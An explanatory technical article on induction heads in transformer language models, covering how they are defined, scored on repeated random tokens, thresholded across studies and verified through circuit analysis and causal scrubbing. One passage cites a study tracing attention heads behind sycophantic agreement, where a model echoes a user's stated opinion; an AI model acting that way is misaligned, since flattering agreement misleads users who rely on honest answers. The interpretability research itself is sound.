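# What counts as an induction head, and how the definition affects claims about in-context learning

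## What an induction head is supposed to do

An induction head is a small component of a transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the current token has appeared earlier in the text, the head finds the token that followed it there and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the name in 2021, and a year later they proposed that these circuits do most of the learning that large models do from their prompts. How well the evidence supports that proposal depends a good deal on which heads count as induction heads.

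### The pattern

The first Harry Potter novel opens with "Mr and Mrs Dursley", and "Mrs Dursley was thin and blonde" appears some lines later. When a language model reaches the second "Mrs", an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Mrs", which is the "D" of "Dursley", and raises the probability the model assigns to "D" as the next token. After "D", the head does the same with the token that followed "D" earlier, and so on to the end of the name. The usual shorthand is [A][B] ... [A] → [B]. A and B can be any tokens, so the head does not rely on a memorised table of which words tend to go together. Completing a sequence by matching identical tokens is called literal induction.

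The same rule gives the wrong prediction at "Mrs Potter". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compared a model's predictions on this passage before and after the short stretch of training in which induction heads form. The last fragment of "The Dursleys" became much easier for the model to predict, because the whole sequence had occurred before. The first token of "Potter" became harder, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs" and the model now predicted it a third time. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that one paragraph of a novel is anecdotal evidence, but the error is informative because a model that had simply become better at English would not be expected to make it.

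*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines the task exactly. At every position, the output is the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank symbol if the current token is new. Trained heads only approximate this. In the first small models where researchers found induction heads, a head with no earlier occurrence to match didn't output a blank symbol, but attended to a special marker at the start of the text and did nothing.

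### Heads, circuits and logits

A transformer keeps a vector for every token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors, computes something and adds the result to them, so after any layer, the vector at a position is the sum of the original token's representation and everything the layers so far have written there. This running sum is called the residual stream. The interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of component that write to it. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform what is already at a position.

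Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. A head computes a query, W_Q x_i, for the position it is updating, and a key, W_K x_j, for that position and each one before it. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales it, and passes the results through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. Call these weights A_ij. The head then adds the following vector to position i:

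Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which named induction heads, splits this computation into two separate parts. The QK circuit, made up of W_Q and W_K, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, made up of W_V and W_O, determines what it writes as a result. In the Dursley example, the QK circuit has to put the weight on "D" and the OV circuit has to use what is there to make the model more likely to predict "D", but a head can do the first without the second.

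After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can take one head's output by itself and calculate how much it adds directly to the logit for "D". This calculation leaves out whatever later layers do with the output. Ablation, the other standard tool, includes those later effects. The researcher deletes the head's output, or replaces it with its average over many texts, and measures what the model can no longer do.

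### Why one head is not enough

At the second "Mrs", the head must pick out "D" solely because "Mrs" came right before it. But the attention score compares only the vector at the second "Mrs" with the vector at "D", and in the first layer the vector at "D" contains no information about the token right before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) states that B and the second A (here, "D" and the second "Mrs") start out with no shared information.

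An earlier head can supply it. A previous-token head writes, at each position, which token came just before. After it has acted, the vector at "D" also carries the information "preceded by Mrs", and a head in a later layer can match its query for "Mrs" against that. Elhage and colleagues describe the trick as computing the keys from tokens shifted one place back, so that a search for the current token lands on the one after it. (Checking for this circuit in a real model is a separate job, with its own difficulties.)

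One-layer models do copy, and on ordinary text their copying can look like induction. Elhage and colleagues found an example in how tokenizers treat names. " Ralph" with a space before it is typically a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads in one-layer models attended from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predicted "alph". The prediction is correct and comes from the context, but it doesn't require an earlier "R" followed by "alph". The head uses a learned association between particular tokens, so it would fail on an arbitrary pair.

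Sanford and colleagues proved that this limit comes from the architecture, not from training. A one-layer transformer with h attention heads, m-dimensional vectors and p bits of numerical precision can do the induction task on sequences of length n only if the product hmp grows at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer can do it with a constant number of heads and dimensions, and with p growing only as the logarithm of n.

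The proof uses the model to solve a communication problem. Alice holds a string of k bits, Bob holds a position in that string, and Bob must name the bit at his position after a single message from Alice. No scheme can always succeed with a message shorter than k bits. The proof interleaves the two inputs into one sequence. Each of Alice's bits follows a token of Bob's, which is "?" at the position he wants and 0 everywhere else. The sequence ends with another "?", so a model that does induction must output the bit Bob needs. In a one-layer model, what Alice's bits contribute to the attention average does not depend on where Bob puts his "?", so Alice can compute their total contribution in advance and send it in roughly hmp bits. Since Bob can recover his bit from this message, hmp cannot be much smaller than k.

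The bound applies to the standard architecture. Olsson and colleagues avoided it by modifying a one-layer model so that each token's key was mixed with the previous token's key. The modified model learned to use its context in a way that ordinary one-layer models never did.

### Two measures of in-context learning

In-context learning occurs when material in a model's prompt improves its predictions without changing its weights. Researchers measure it in two ways.

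One measure of in-context learning uses the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Loss tends to fall as the context grows; in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), it fell roughly as a power of the token's position. Olsson and colleagues measured this with a single score, the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. They say the two positions were somewhat arbitrary but that other choices gave similar results. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) reverses the sign so that higher means better, and calls the score the token-loss difference. In the models of Olsson and colleagues, this difference settled at about 0.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which means that the geometric average of the probability given to the correct token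 was about one and a half times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th.

The other measure is few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model answers a new case correctly when the prompt first gives some worked examples of the task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made this the familiar sense of "in-context learning" with GPT-3, typically using 10 to 100 examples. Yin and Steinhardt use ten.

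Model size affects few-shot performance and the token-loss difference differently. Brown and colleagues found that few-shot performance rose steeply as models grew, but the token-loss difference was nearly the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. Large models do predict better at every position, but most of their advantage over small ones appears within the first ten tokens, and a score that starts counting at the 50th token does not measure it. Olsson and colleagues had chosen the token-loss difference because they wanted a measure that did not depend on the choice of task, and partly on the understanding that general loss correlates, on average, with performance on specific tasks. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the two measures capture different things. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026)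 reports both and calls them "related but distinct".

### Where the name came from

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs because these were simple enough to analyze. In the two-layer model they examined most closely, hardly any heads worked in combination, except that one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, fed its output into the keys of several second-layer heads. Those second-layer heads tended to attend to earlier copies of the token that came next. They still did so when the researchers ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language is no help. Their weights also had the properties that matching and copying would require. Elhage and colleagues called them induction heads and described them as repeating earlier sequences "both exactly and approximately".

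The name originally covered an attention pattern, an effect on the output, an interaction with an earlier head, and a characteristic pattern in the weights. These occurred together in a two-layer model, so nobody had to choose one as the definition. A year later, Olsson and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, conceded that they had been "a bit vague" about this. They also explained that the name comes from an analogy with inductive reasoning: if B followed A before, B will probably follow A again.

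"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" covered large models, where MLPs make the weights much harder to analyse, so it defined induction heads by their behaviour. Under this definition, an induction head is any head that does two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens: it attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output raises that token's logit (copying). The definition does not require a previous-token head.

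Later papers use the term in different ways. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* defines an induction head as two attention layers, so the name covers both heads in the pair. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building transformers by hand, uses the term for a whole transformer that performs the task, which it defines as a function from strings to strings. Barez and colleagues use "induction head" only for the second head and call the pair the induction circuit, which is the least confusing of these conventions.

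### The claim

Olsson and colleagues argue that large models contain circuits with "the same or similar mechanism" to the induction heads of two-layer models. They claim that these circuits go beyond copying random tokens to complete patterns of the form [A\*][B\*] ... [A] → [B], where A\* only resembles A and B\* only resembles B, and that they "implement most in-context learning in large models".

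The looser pattern is fuzzy induction. Suppose a translation prompt contains the English words "my brother" and, later, a French version that has reached "mon". A head doing fuzzy induction would treat "my" as a near match for "mon", attend to "brother", and make the model more likely to predict "frère". Literal induction is the special case in which the match is exact. The thesis doesn't specify what counts as a match, requiring only that the items be "similar in some space".

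Olsson and colleagues deliberately defined induction heads more narrowly than the claim they wanted to make about them. A head qualifies by copying random tokens, a test that includes no near matches and does not examine how the head produces its behaviour. They then tried to show that the heads that pass this test also handle near matches, account for most of what large models gain from their prompts, and use the mechanism found in small models. None of these follows from the definition, so each needs its own evidence.

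## Labelling heads by their scores on repeated random tokens

In most papers that report induction heads in a large model, researchers found them by feeding the model a string of random tokens, repeating the string, and recording where every attention head attends during the repeat. They label a head an induction head if it consistently attends to the token that induction would pick. The test needs no analysis of the weights, so it works on models of any size. But researchers use several versions of it, and different versions may label different heads.

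### The two original scores

In an appendix, Olsson and colleagues give a score for each of the two properties in their definition, prefix matching and copying.

The prefix-matching score uses a sequence of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones in the vocabulary. The model is run on four consecutive copies of this sequence, with a start-of-sequence marker in front. From the second copy onwards, every token has appeared before, and the score is the head's average attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences. The final score is the average over ten different sequences.

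In [A][B] ... [A], the score is meant to measure attention from the second A to B, but the published wording names the token before the first A. Olsson and colleagues' appendix describes attention to "the tokens that preceded the same token in earlier repeats". Their main text originally had the correct wording, "preceded by the current token", but in September 2022 they changed "preceded by" to "followed by". They also describe the target as "the token which induction would suggest comes next", which can only be B. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) applied both scores to OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. Its pseudo-code confirms that B is the target, since it finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and moves one position forward.

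For the copying score, Olsson and colleagues use 25 random tokens without repeating them. They convert a head's output at a position into changes in the logits, skipping all later layers. They then subtract the mean change, set negative values to zero, and calculate the share of the remaining increase that goes to the token the head is attending to.

Suppose the sample contains only "lamp", "seven", "ox" and "green", and the head is attending to "green". Relative to the mean, its output changes the four logits by −1, 0.5, −0.5 and 3. Setting the negative values to zero leaves 0.5 for "seven" and 3 for "green", so the share is 3/3.5, or about 0.86. (Olsson and colleagues give the range of their ratio as 0 to 0.5, which they stretch to run from −1 to 1. A plain share would run from 0 to 1, so their calculation must differ from this one in some detail.)

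Bansal and colleagues compute a slightly different copying score. Because a head usually divides its attention among several tokens, they use the token that receives the most. They compare it only with tokens that the head could have attended to, and they don't scale the result.

A high copying score means that a head promotes whatever tokens it attends to, regardless of why it attends to them. It is not evidence of induction, because the tokens in the copying test do not repeat. The prefix-matching score does not measure the head's output, so the definition requires both prefix matching and copying. In small models without MLPs, both scores agreed well with measures that Olsson and colleagues calculated from the weights.

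### A prefix-matching score by hand

Yin and Steinhardt use a simpler layout with only two copies. They draw 50 tokens, r_1 to r_50, and repeat them as r'_1 to r'_50. For a head a, they add up the attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it the first time:

S(a, r) = Σ_{i=1}^{50} a(r'_i → r_{i+1})

They divide this by the total attention, which puts the score between 0 and 1, and take the mean over 1,000 random sequences.

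This example works through the whole calculation with four tokens. The model reads "lamp seven ox green lamp seven ox green", and the last column gives made-up attention weights for one head.

| Position | Current token | Token that followed it before | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | lamp | seven (position 2) | 0.9 |
| 6 | seven | ox (position 3) | 0.8 |
| 7 | ox | green (position 4) | 0.7 |
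| 8 | green | lamp (position 5) | 0.4 |

The weights add up to 2.8. Each of the four positions distributes a total attention of 1, so the score is 2.8/4 = 0.7.

In the last row, the token that followed the first "green" is the "lamp" that opens the second copy, so the target lies in the second copy. The same happens at the end of Yin and Steinhardt's sum, where r_51 must be r'_1. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) leaves the last token out of its version. Leaving it out here would raise the score to 0.8. With 50 tokens, this choice changes the score by at most 0.02, but a single term has more weight in that paper's sequences of 8 to 20 tokens.

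Sequence length also changes what a score means. A head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far would score 0.16 in the four-token example and about 0.014 with two copies of 50 tokens. With two copies of 8 to 20 tokens it would score about 0.03 to 0.09, and Chen, Luo and Pan put the noise early in training at roughly 0.1. A score of 0.1 is therefore noise in their set-up, but in Yin and Steinhardt's it is about seven times the score for even attention.

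With four copies, a token in the fourth copy has three correct places to attend to, so the score depends on whether the attention on them is added or averaged. Bansal and colleagues add it, so a perfect head scores 1. Olsson and colleagues describe averaging all the relevant attention entries. Read literally, that would limit even a perfect head to 0.5, because each of the 25 tokens has six such entries across the later copies (one, then two, then three) but only 3 units of attention to divide among them. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, also use four copies and describe an average, but their highest scores reach 0.98, so they must have added the attention as Bansal and colleagues did.

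### Why random tokens, and what they cost

In ordinary text, a head can attend to the right token without doing induction. Olsson and colleagues were concerned about simple copying heads, such as the one-layer heads that completed "R" with "alph". These attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, even if those tokens have never followed the current one. In a random sequence, no continuation is more plausible than another, and only the order of the tokens in the first copy helps predict the second. Bansal and colleagues also used random tokens, excluding the 4 percent most common and the 4 percent least common, to keep what the model memorised in training from affecting the scores.

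If every random sequence has the same length, a head can score well without matching tokens. With 50-token sequences, for example, the right token in the previous copy is always 49 positions back, so a head that attended 49 positions back regardless of content would get a perfect score in a two-copy test. Varying the length prevents this. Bansal and colleagues used lengths from 25 to 223 tokens, though they did so to suit OPT-66B's long context, and Chen, Luo and Pan draw a new length for each sequence. Nobody has reported a head that exploits a fixed length, and it would be a strange thing for a model to learn, but a fixed-length test cannot rule one out.

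The more serious drawback is that the input resembles almost nothing in the training data. There are exceptions: Chen, Luo and Pan searched for the training samples that did most to strengthen induction heads, and some consisted of "Aczg" repeated over and over. A head might still behave differently on real text. Olsson and colleagues found a case of this when they forgot to include the start-of-sequence marker in the copying test, and some heads that did prefix matching on real data got anomalously low scores. This is probably because an unrepeated sequence gives an induction head nothing to match, so without the marker to attend to by default, its attention has to go somewhere arbitrary.

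One alternative is to repeat real text. Tom Lieberum, who replicated the work for Olsson and colleagues, gave public models a Harry Potter passage with its first paragraph repeated. In one head of GPT-2 XL, almost every token in the repeated paragraph attended to the token that had followed it in the original. This shows that the behaviour occurs in English prose, but real text is a weaker control than random tokens because a model could find the right token plausible even without the repetition.

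In *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) scored the same heads on repeated random tokens and on task prompts. They studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B trained further on text and speech, with the speech cut into discrete tokens. For the random test, they used four copies of a sequence of 50 random tokens, drawn from the text vocabulary, the speech vocabulary or both. For the other test, they used prompts that asked the model to read sentences aloud after a few examples. Whenever a token in a prompt had occurred before, they measured its attention to the token that had followed the earlier occurrence.

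The scores had a similar distribution across the heads on both kinds of input, and Pouw and colleagues conclude that heads that match prefixes strongly on random sequences behave similarly on well-formed ones. This gives some reassurance about the random test, but they compare only the overall pattern of scores and do not count how many of the top heads on one input are also top heads on the other. They do make that count for the two kinds of token within the prompts, where only 25 of the 50 heads with the highest scores on speech tokens were also among the top 50 on text tokens. Even a score from real prompts is based only on exact repeats, so it misses heads that match tokens with similar meanings.

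### From two scores to one

Crosbie and Shutova computed only the prefix-matching score. So did Yin and Steinhardt, who call it the induction score, and Pouw and colleagues. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) also drops the copying score. It studies how induction heads relate to neurons that become more active when a model gets stuck repeating text.

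Crosbie and Shutova explain in a footnote that they study "behavioural induction heads" and that a true induction head needs mechanistic verification, but that they write "induction heads" for simplicity. They justify using only the prefix matching score by citing Bansal and colleagues for the claim that high prefix matching is specific to induction heads, whereas less relevant heads also tend to copy.

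Bansal and colleagues ranked OPT-66B's heads by their importance for 14 language tasks, then removed them in steps, starting with the least important, and tracked how much of the model's total prefix-matching and copying scores remained. Most of the prefix-matching total remained after they removed 20 percent of the heads, and it began to fall sharply only after 40 percent. The copying total fell quickly and steadily from the start. So even heads that matter little for these tasks can copy, and a high copying score is poor evidence that a head is an induction head.

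That is a good reason not to use the copying score alone, but it does not show that the prefix-matching score is enough. Even if many other heads copy, a head that does not copy is still not an induction head. To justify dropping the copying score, one would have to show that heads with high prefix-matching scores nearly always copy too. Bansal and colleagues' totals cannot show this, because they add up each score separately over all the remaining heads. Bansal and colleagues found fewer heads with high prefix-matching scores than with high copying scores, and called a head a plausible induction head only if it could do both prefix matching and copying.

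Doan and colleagues rely on the same experiment but misdescribe it. Bansal and colleagues removed heads in order of importance for the tasks, and a steady fall in the total copying score is then compatible with very unequal copying. Doan and colleagues say the heads were removed in ascending order of copying score, and that the total fell almost linearly from the first heads. If that had happened, nearly all heads would copy about equally well, and the copying score really would be useless.

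Doan and colleagues also describe the prefix-matching score in two incompatible ways. In one sentence they correctly call it attention to the token that the model should generate next, but in another they call it attention to the current token's earlier occurrence, which would pick out heads that detect duplicates.

There are better arguments for using only the prefix-matching score. Olsson and colleagues found that heads with positive prefix-matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores, and that this relationship was stronger among the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. If this held in every model, the copying score would add little for those top heads. The copying score also has a weakness in large models. It measures only what a head adds directly to the logits, so it misses any contribution that a later layer turns into the prediction of B.

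Chen, Luo and Pan provide some indirect evidence on the other side. To find the training samples that help an induction head develop, they estimated how each sample affects a measure of the head's behaviour. Their main measure was how much the head directly raises the logit of the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, which depends on both the QK and the OV circuit. They also tried the prefix-matching score, which depends only on attention. When they added extra copies of the selected samples to the training data, those chosen with the prefix-matching score had a weaker effect. They conclude that matching the right prefix is not enough to capture what an induction head does.

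This experiment compared two ways of choosing training data, so it doesn't show that an attention-only measure labels the wrong heads. Such a measure ignores the weights that do the copying, which could make it worse at finding useful samples even if it identifies the right heads. Chen, Luo and Pan themselves used a prefix-matching score to find their heads and follow their development.

They also report a check that supports using the single score. In Pythia-14M, the smallest model they studied, they removed one head and measured how far the correct token's logit fell on a synthetic copying task. This drop grew during training along with the head's prefix-matching score, and both responded in the same way when the researchers added or withheld influential samples. They call the score a "robust proxy", but they had chosen this head because it was the strongest induction head in a model with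 only 24 heads. The check shows that attention and copying developed together in a head that does both. It does not show how many high-scoring heads in a larger model attend without copying.

### Where to draw the line

Whichever scores researchers use, they must choose a cut-off above which a head counts as an induction head. Olsson and colleagues describe a continuum of scores, with a clear subset of heads far above chance, and do not set a fixed cut-off. The distribution was sharper in their small models than in their large ones, so the choice of cut-off matters more in large models, which are the ones people most want to know about.

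The most common solution is to take a fixed share of the heads. Yin and Steinhardt use the top 2 percent, following earlier work on function vector heads, to separate meaningful heads from a long tail that act as neither induction heads nor function vector heads. That is one head in their smallest model, which has 48, and 24 in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200. A rule like this labels some heads as induction heads in every model, even one that has none, such as a one-layer transformer with a few hundred heads.

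A fixed score avoids that problem but is hard to apply across versions of the test, because length and the treatment of multiple copies both affect the result. Crosbie and Shutova report that about 3 percent of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher, which they take to indicate some specialisation in prefix matching. They remove the top 1 percent and the top 3 percent of heads in their experiments, so the larger group in this model includes heads that score only about 0.3. This puts very different heads under one name. The best head in the group gives 98 percent of its attention to the tokens that induction would pick, while the weakest gives them less than a third, though that is still about twenty times what they would get if attention were spread evenly.

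Recent work rarely sets thresholds on both scores. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) did so in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They had found ten heads that carry a user's stated opinion to the point where the model answers, and wanted to know whether these were just induction heads copying the user's words. They counted a head as an induction head only if it scored above the 95th percentile on both prefix matching and copying, and none of the ten did.

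| Study | Model | Random test sequence | Scores used | Which heads count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Models with up to 13 billion parameters | 25 tokens, four copies (one copy for copying) | Both | No fixed cut-off |
| Bansal and colleagues | OPT-66B | 25 to 223 tokens, four copies (unrepeated for copying) | Both | High on both, no fixed cut-off |
| Crosbie and Shutova | Llama-3-8B, InternLM2-20B | 50 tokens, four copies | Prefix matching | Top 1% and top 3% |
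| Yin and Steinhardt | 12 models, 70 million to 7 billion parameters | 50 tokens, two copies | Prefix matching | Top 2% |
| Doan and colleagues | Mainly Llama-3.1-8B | 50 tokens, four copies | Prefix matching | Up to the top 3% |
| Chen, Luo and Pan | Pythia, 14 to 160 million parameters | 8 to 20 tokens, two copies | Prefix matching | Strongest head in each model |
| Pouw and colleagues | SpiritLM | 50 tokens, four copies (main results use real prompts) | Prefix matching | Top 50 for each kind of token |
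| Chen, Ying and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50 tokens, two copies | Both | Above the 95th percentile on both |

### Thirty-one heads or seven

The number of heads labelled as induction heads in Llama models depends heavily on the rule used. Crosbie and Shutova found that 3 percent of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, or about 31, scored 0.3 or above. Doan and colleagues also get 31 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only because they take the top 3 percent of its 1,024 heads. Chen, Ying and colleagues find seven in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

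These numbers come from three different models with the same number of heads. Llama-3.1 is a later release than Llama-3, and the Instruct version has had further training to follow instructions. Further training may change the scores. Pouw and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B generally scored higher on random tokens than SpiritLM, which was made by training Llama-2-7B further, though they regard this result as preliminary.

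The tests also differ. Crosbie and Shutova used four copies and averaged over five sequences, whereas Chen, Ying and colleagues used two copies and 30 sequences. Crosbie and Shutova excluded tokens based on how common they were, while Chen, Ying and colleagues drew tokens from the middle of the vocabulary to avoid special tokens. The thresholds are also of different kinds, since one is a fixed score of 0.3 and the other is a percentile.

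The copying requirement is enough to explain why Chen, Ying and colleagues labelled only seven heads. Without it, their 95th-percentile cutoff on the prefix-matching score would have labelled 5 percent of the 1,024 heads, or about 51, which is more than Crosbie and Shutova labelled.

The copying score used by Chen, Ying and colleagues is, if anything, closer to the definition than the original score from Olsson and colleagues. It measures copying on the repeated sequence, at the positions where induction should happen, while the original used unrepeated tokens. The newer score compares how much the head directly raises the logit of the correct next token with its effect on the logits of 512 random tokens that do not appear in the sequence.

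If the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would pass both thresholds by chance. Seven is more than that, which fits the association that Olsson and colleagues reported, but the association is too loose for one score to replace the other. The top-3-percent rule, applied to the same prefix-matching scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, would select 31 heads, all of them among the 51 that pass the prefix-matching threshold. At most seven of those 51 also pass the copying threshold, so at least 24 of the 31 would fail it.

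Some of those 24 heads may still copy to some extent. Only the top 5 percent of heads can pass the threshold, however many copy, and the score doesn't measure what later layers do with a head's output. Still, if removing the top 3 percent of prefix-matching heads damages a model like this one, the damage could come largely from heads that are not among its strong copiers.

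## Labelling heads by checking the circuit

The scores record where a head attends and which tokens it promotes. They don't show how the head finds the right token, which it can do in more than one way. To establish the mechanism, researchers multiply out the weights that connect one head to another, or block particular paths through the model and measure how much performance drops.

### The two-head circuit

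In the Dursley example, a previous-token head marks "D" as preceded by "Mrs", and a later induction head uses that mark to find "D". The mark and the identity of "D" are in different subspaces (sets of directions), so later heads can read either one separately.

The induction head's query comes from the current token, and its key weights read the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because one head's output goes into another head's key. When query and key match, the OV circuit reads the identity of "D" from the other subspace and copies it to the output.

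In an attention-only model, the QK circuit of a second-layer head expands into a sum of terms, one for each pair of routes by which tokens can reach the query and the key. The term that does induction is

Id ⊗ A ⊗ W

The tensor product ⊗ has three separate factors. Id, the identity, means that the query uses the token at its own position. A is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, which moves information on the key side one place forward. W is a matrix of attention scores for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. If A puts all its weight one place back, this term adds W[a, b] to the score, where a is the current token and b is the token before the candidate. For induction, W[a, b] must be large when a and b are the same token.

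With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, W has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the matrix maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. A positive eigenvalue of W means, roughly, that the attention score rises when the current token and the token before the candidate belong to the same group. A positive eigenvalue of the full OV matrix, which maps the attended token to the logits, means roughly that attending to a token in some group raises the logits of that group. The group may be the various capitalisations of one word, in which case the effect is close to literal copying, or it may be all plural words.

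*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gives the usual summary statistic, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their magnitudes. It is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive and around 0 for a random matrix. It is not quite the fraction of positive eigenvalues, though people often call it that. Eigenvalues of 5, 1 and −2 give 0.5, although two of the three are positive.

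The statistic can also be misleading. The two-token matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but the first token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence, but not proof, of copying "on average".

### The corner of the plot

Elhage and colleagues plotted the heads of their two-layer model by their OV and QK statistics. All the induction heads fell in the corner where both are highest. The OV statistic alone could not have separated them from other heads, since 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model also copied strongly.

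They raise the objection that this might be circular, since they had chosen these heads for their unusually strong K-composition and were now examining the K-composition term. They answer that strong composition need not be positive. A head could depend heavily on the previous-token head to avoid matching tokens, and the selection did not require the OV eigenvalues to be positive either.

The answer to the circularity objection still holds after a later correction to the composition measure. Because of a bug, the measure had responded mainly to the kind of composition that induction needs and had filtered out other kinds, which seems to strengthen the objection. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. But the faulty measure was still a matrix norm, and a matrix has the same norm as its negative, so the measure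 could not have selected for positive eigenvalues over negative ones.

The mechanism is even cleaner in a model trained only on an in-context learning task. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* reduces the weights of a two-layer attention-only model to 19 numbers. The three that grow largest correspond to the previous-token, matching and copying steps. Training with only these three made the induction head emerge slightly sooner.

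The eigenvalue test depends on using the right matrix. *Neural ODE Transformers* (2025) finds positive eigenvalues in both the QK and OV matrices of a model's last layer and concludes that induction heads are "highly probable" there. But if a head's own QK matrix matches similar tokens, the head tends to attend from a token to earlier copies of it. An induction head must attend to the token after the copy, so Elhage and colleagues include the previous-token head's weights in W.

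### A second route to the same token

Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, which uses positions. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. In the second mechanism, an earlier head, called a duplicate-token head, attends from the second "Mrs" to the first and copies back the first one's position, say 12. The induction head uses that position in its query, shifts it forward by one and attends to position 13, where "D" is. This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output now enters the query.

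This route requires position information in the residual stream. GPT-2 adds it there, but the models that Elhage and colleagues studied do not, and neither do models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama.

Both routes put the attention on "D", so a perfect head of either kind gets a perfect prefix-matching score. The difference between the two mechanisms matters when someone intervenes on the model, because removing the previous-token heads should disable the first and leave the second largely intact.

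A head can also use both routes at once. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out tokens using the text on both sides. At a blank, the model has no current token to build a query from, so an earlier head supplies the neighbouring token to both the query and the key. The induction head then uses Q- and K-composition together. When the paper examined one head's OV circuit across the whole vocabulary, the copied token got the largest boost for only about one source token in five.

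*Phase Space Attention* (2026) addresses the same ambiguity in a modified transformer whose keys have direct access to the preceding token. A single layer can then do induction, but the model can still learn the ordinary two-head circuit, and accuracy is not enough to tell which one it learned. Attention statistics didn't settle the question either, because a head that always looks back a fixed distance can score well without any previous-token structure. The paper instead uses ablation and a probe that detects the layer at which the answer becomes readable.

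### Testing the textbook circuit

Positive eigenvalues show that a route exists and has the right sign, but not how much of the head's effect depends on it. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this with a method called causal scrubbing. The researchers state which routes through the model matter, then feed unrelated text to every other route. If they named all the routes that matter, the model's loss should not change.

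The researchers used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. From the attention patterns, they identified one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. They measured the loss on web text, but only where the current token was on a list of tokens after which exact induction helps much more than knowing which words usually go together. They did not select for places where induction gave the right answer.

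The model's loss on these tokens was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received an unrelated text. The heads contribute the difference of 0.053, and the researchers reported what share of it each hypothesis recovered.

In the textbook circuit, the induction heads' values depend only on the embedding of the attended token, their queries only on the embedding of the current token, and their keys only on what the previous-token head copies from one place back. Testing these three claims separately recovered 90, 51 and 79 percent of the gap. Testing them together recovered 35 percent, which leaves the loss at about 0.194.

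| Hypothesis | What it added | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| First refinement | The average effect of all first-layer heads on the same tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Second refinement | The last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Third refinement | The real attention of the previous-token head and of three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
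| Fourth refinement | A simpler account of those three heads, with keys as in the second refinement | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first refinement brought the largest gain. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which adds a transformed copy of it to the residual stream. The induction heads had learned to use these copies along with the original embedding. The textbook circuit included the right tokens but omitted some of the paths that carry their information to the induction heads.

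The second refinement extended the match to more than one token. In [X][A][B] ... [X][A], both X and A match, so a head that uses both can predict B with more confidence than one that uses only A. Letting queries and keys use the last three tokens raised the total from 62 to 76 percent.

Three first-layer heads attend to copies of the current token wherever these occur, so their attention varies from text to text and an average pattern describes them badly. The third refinement left these heads and the previous-token head untouched. This recovered 91 percent but made the hypothesis much less specific about what those heads do. To make it more specific, the fourth refinement treated the three heads as if they always attended to the current token itself. This should give almost the same output, because every copy of a token has the same embedding in the first layer. The fourth refinement recovered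 86 percent.

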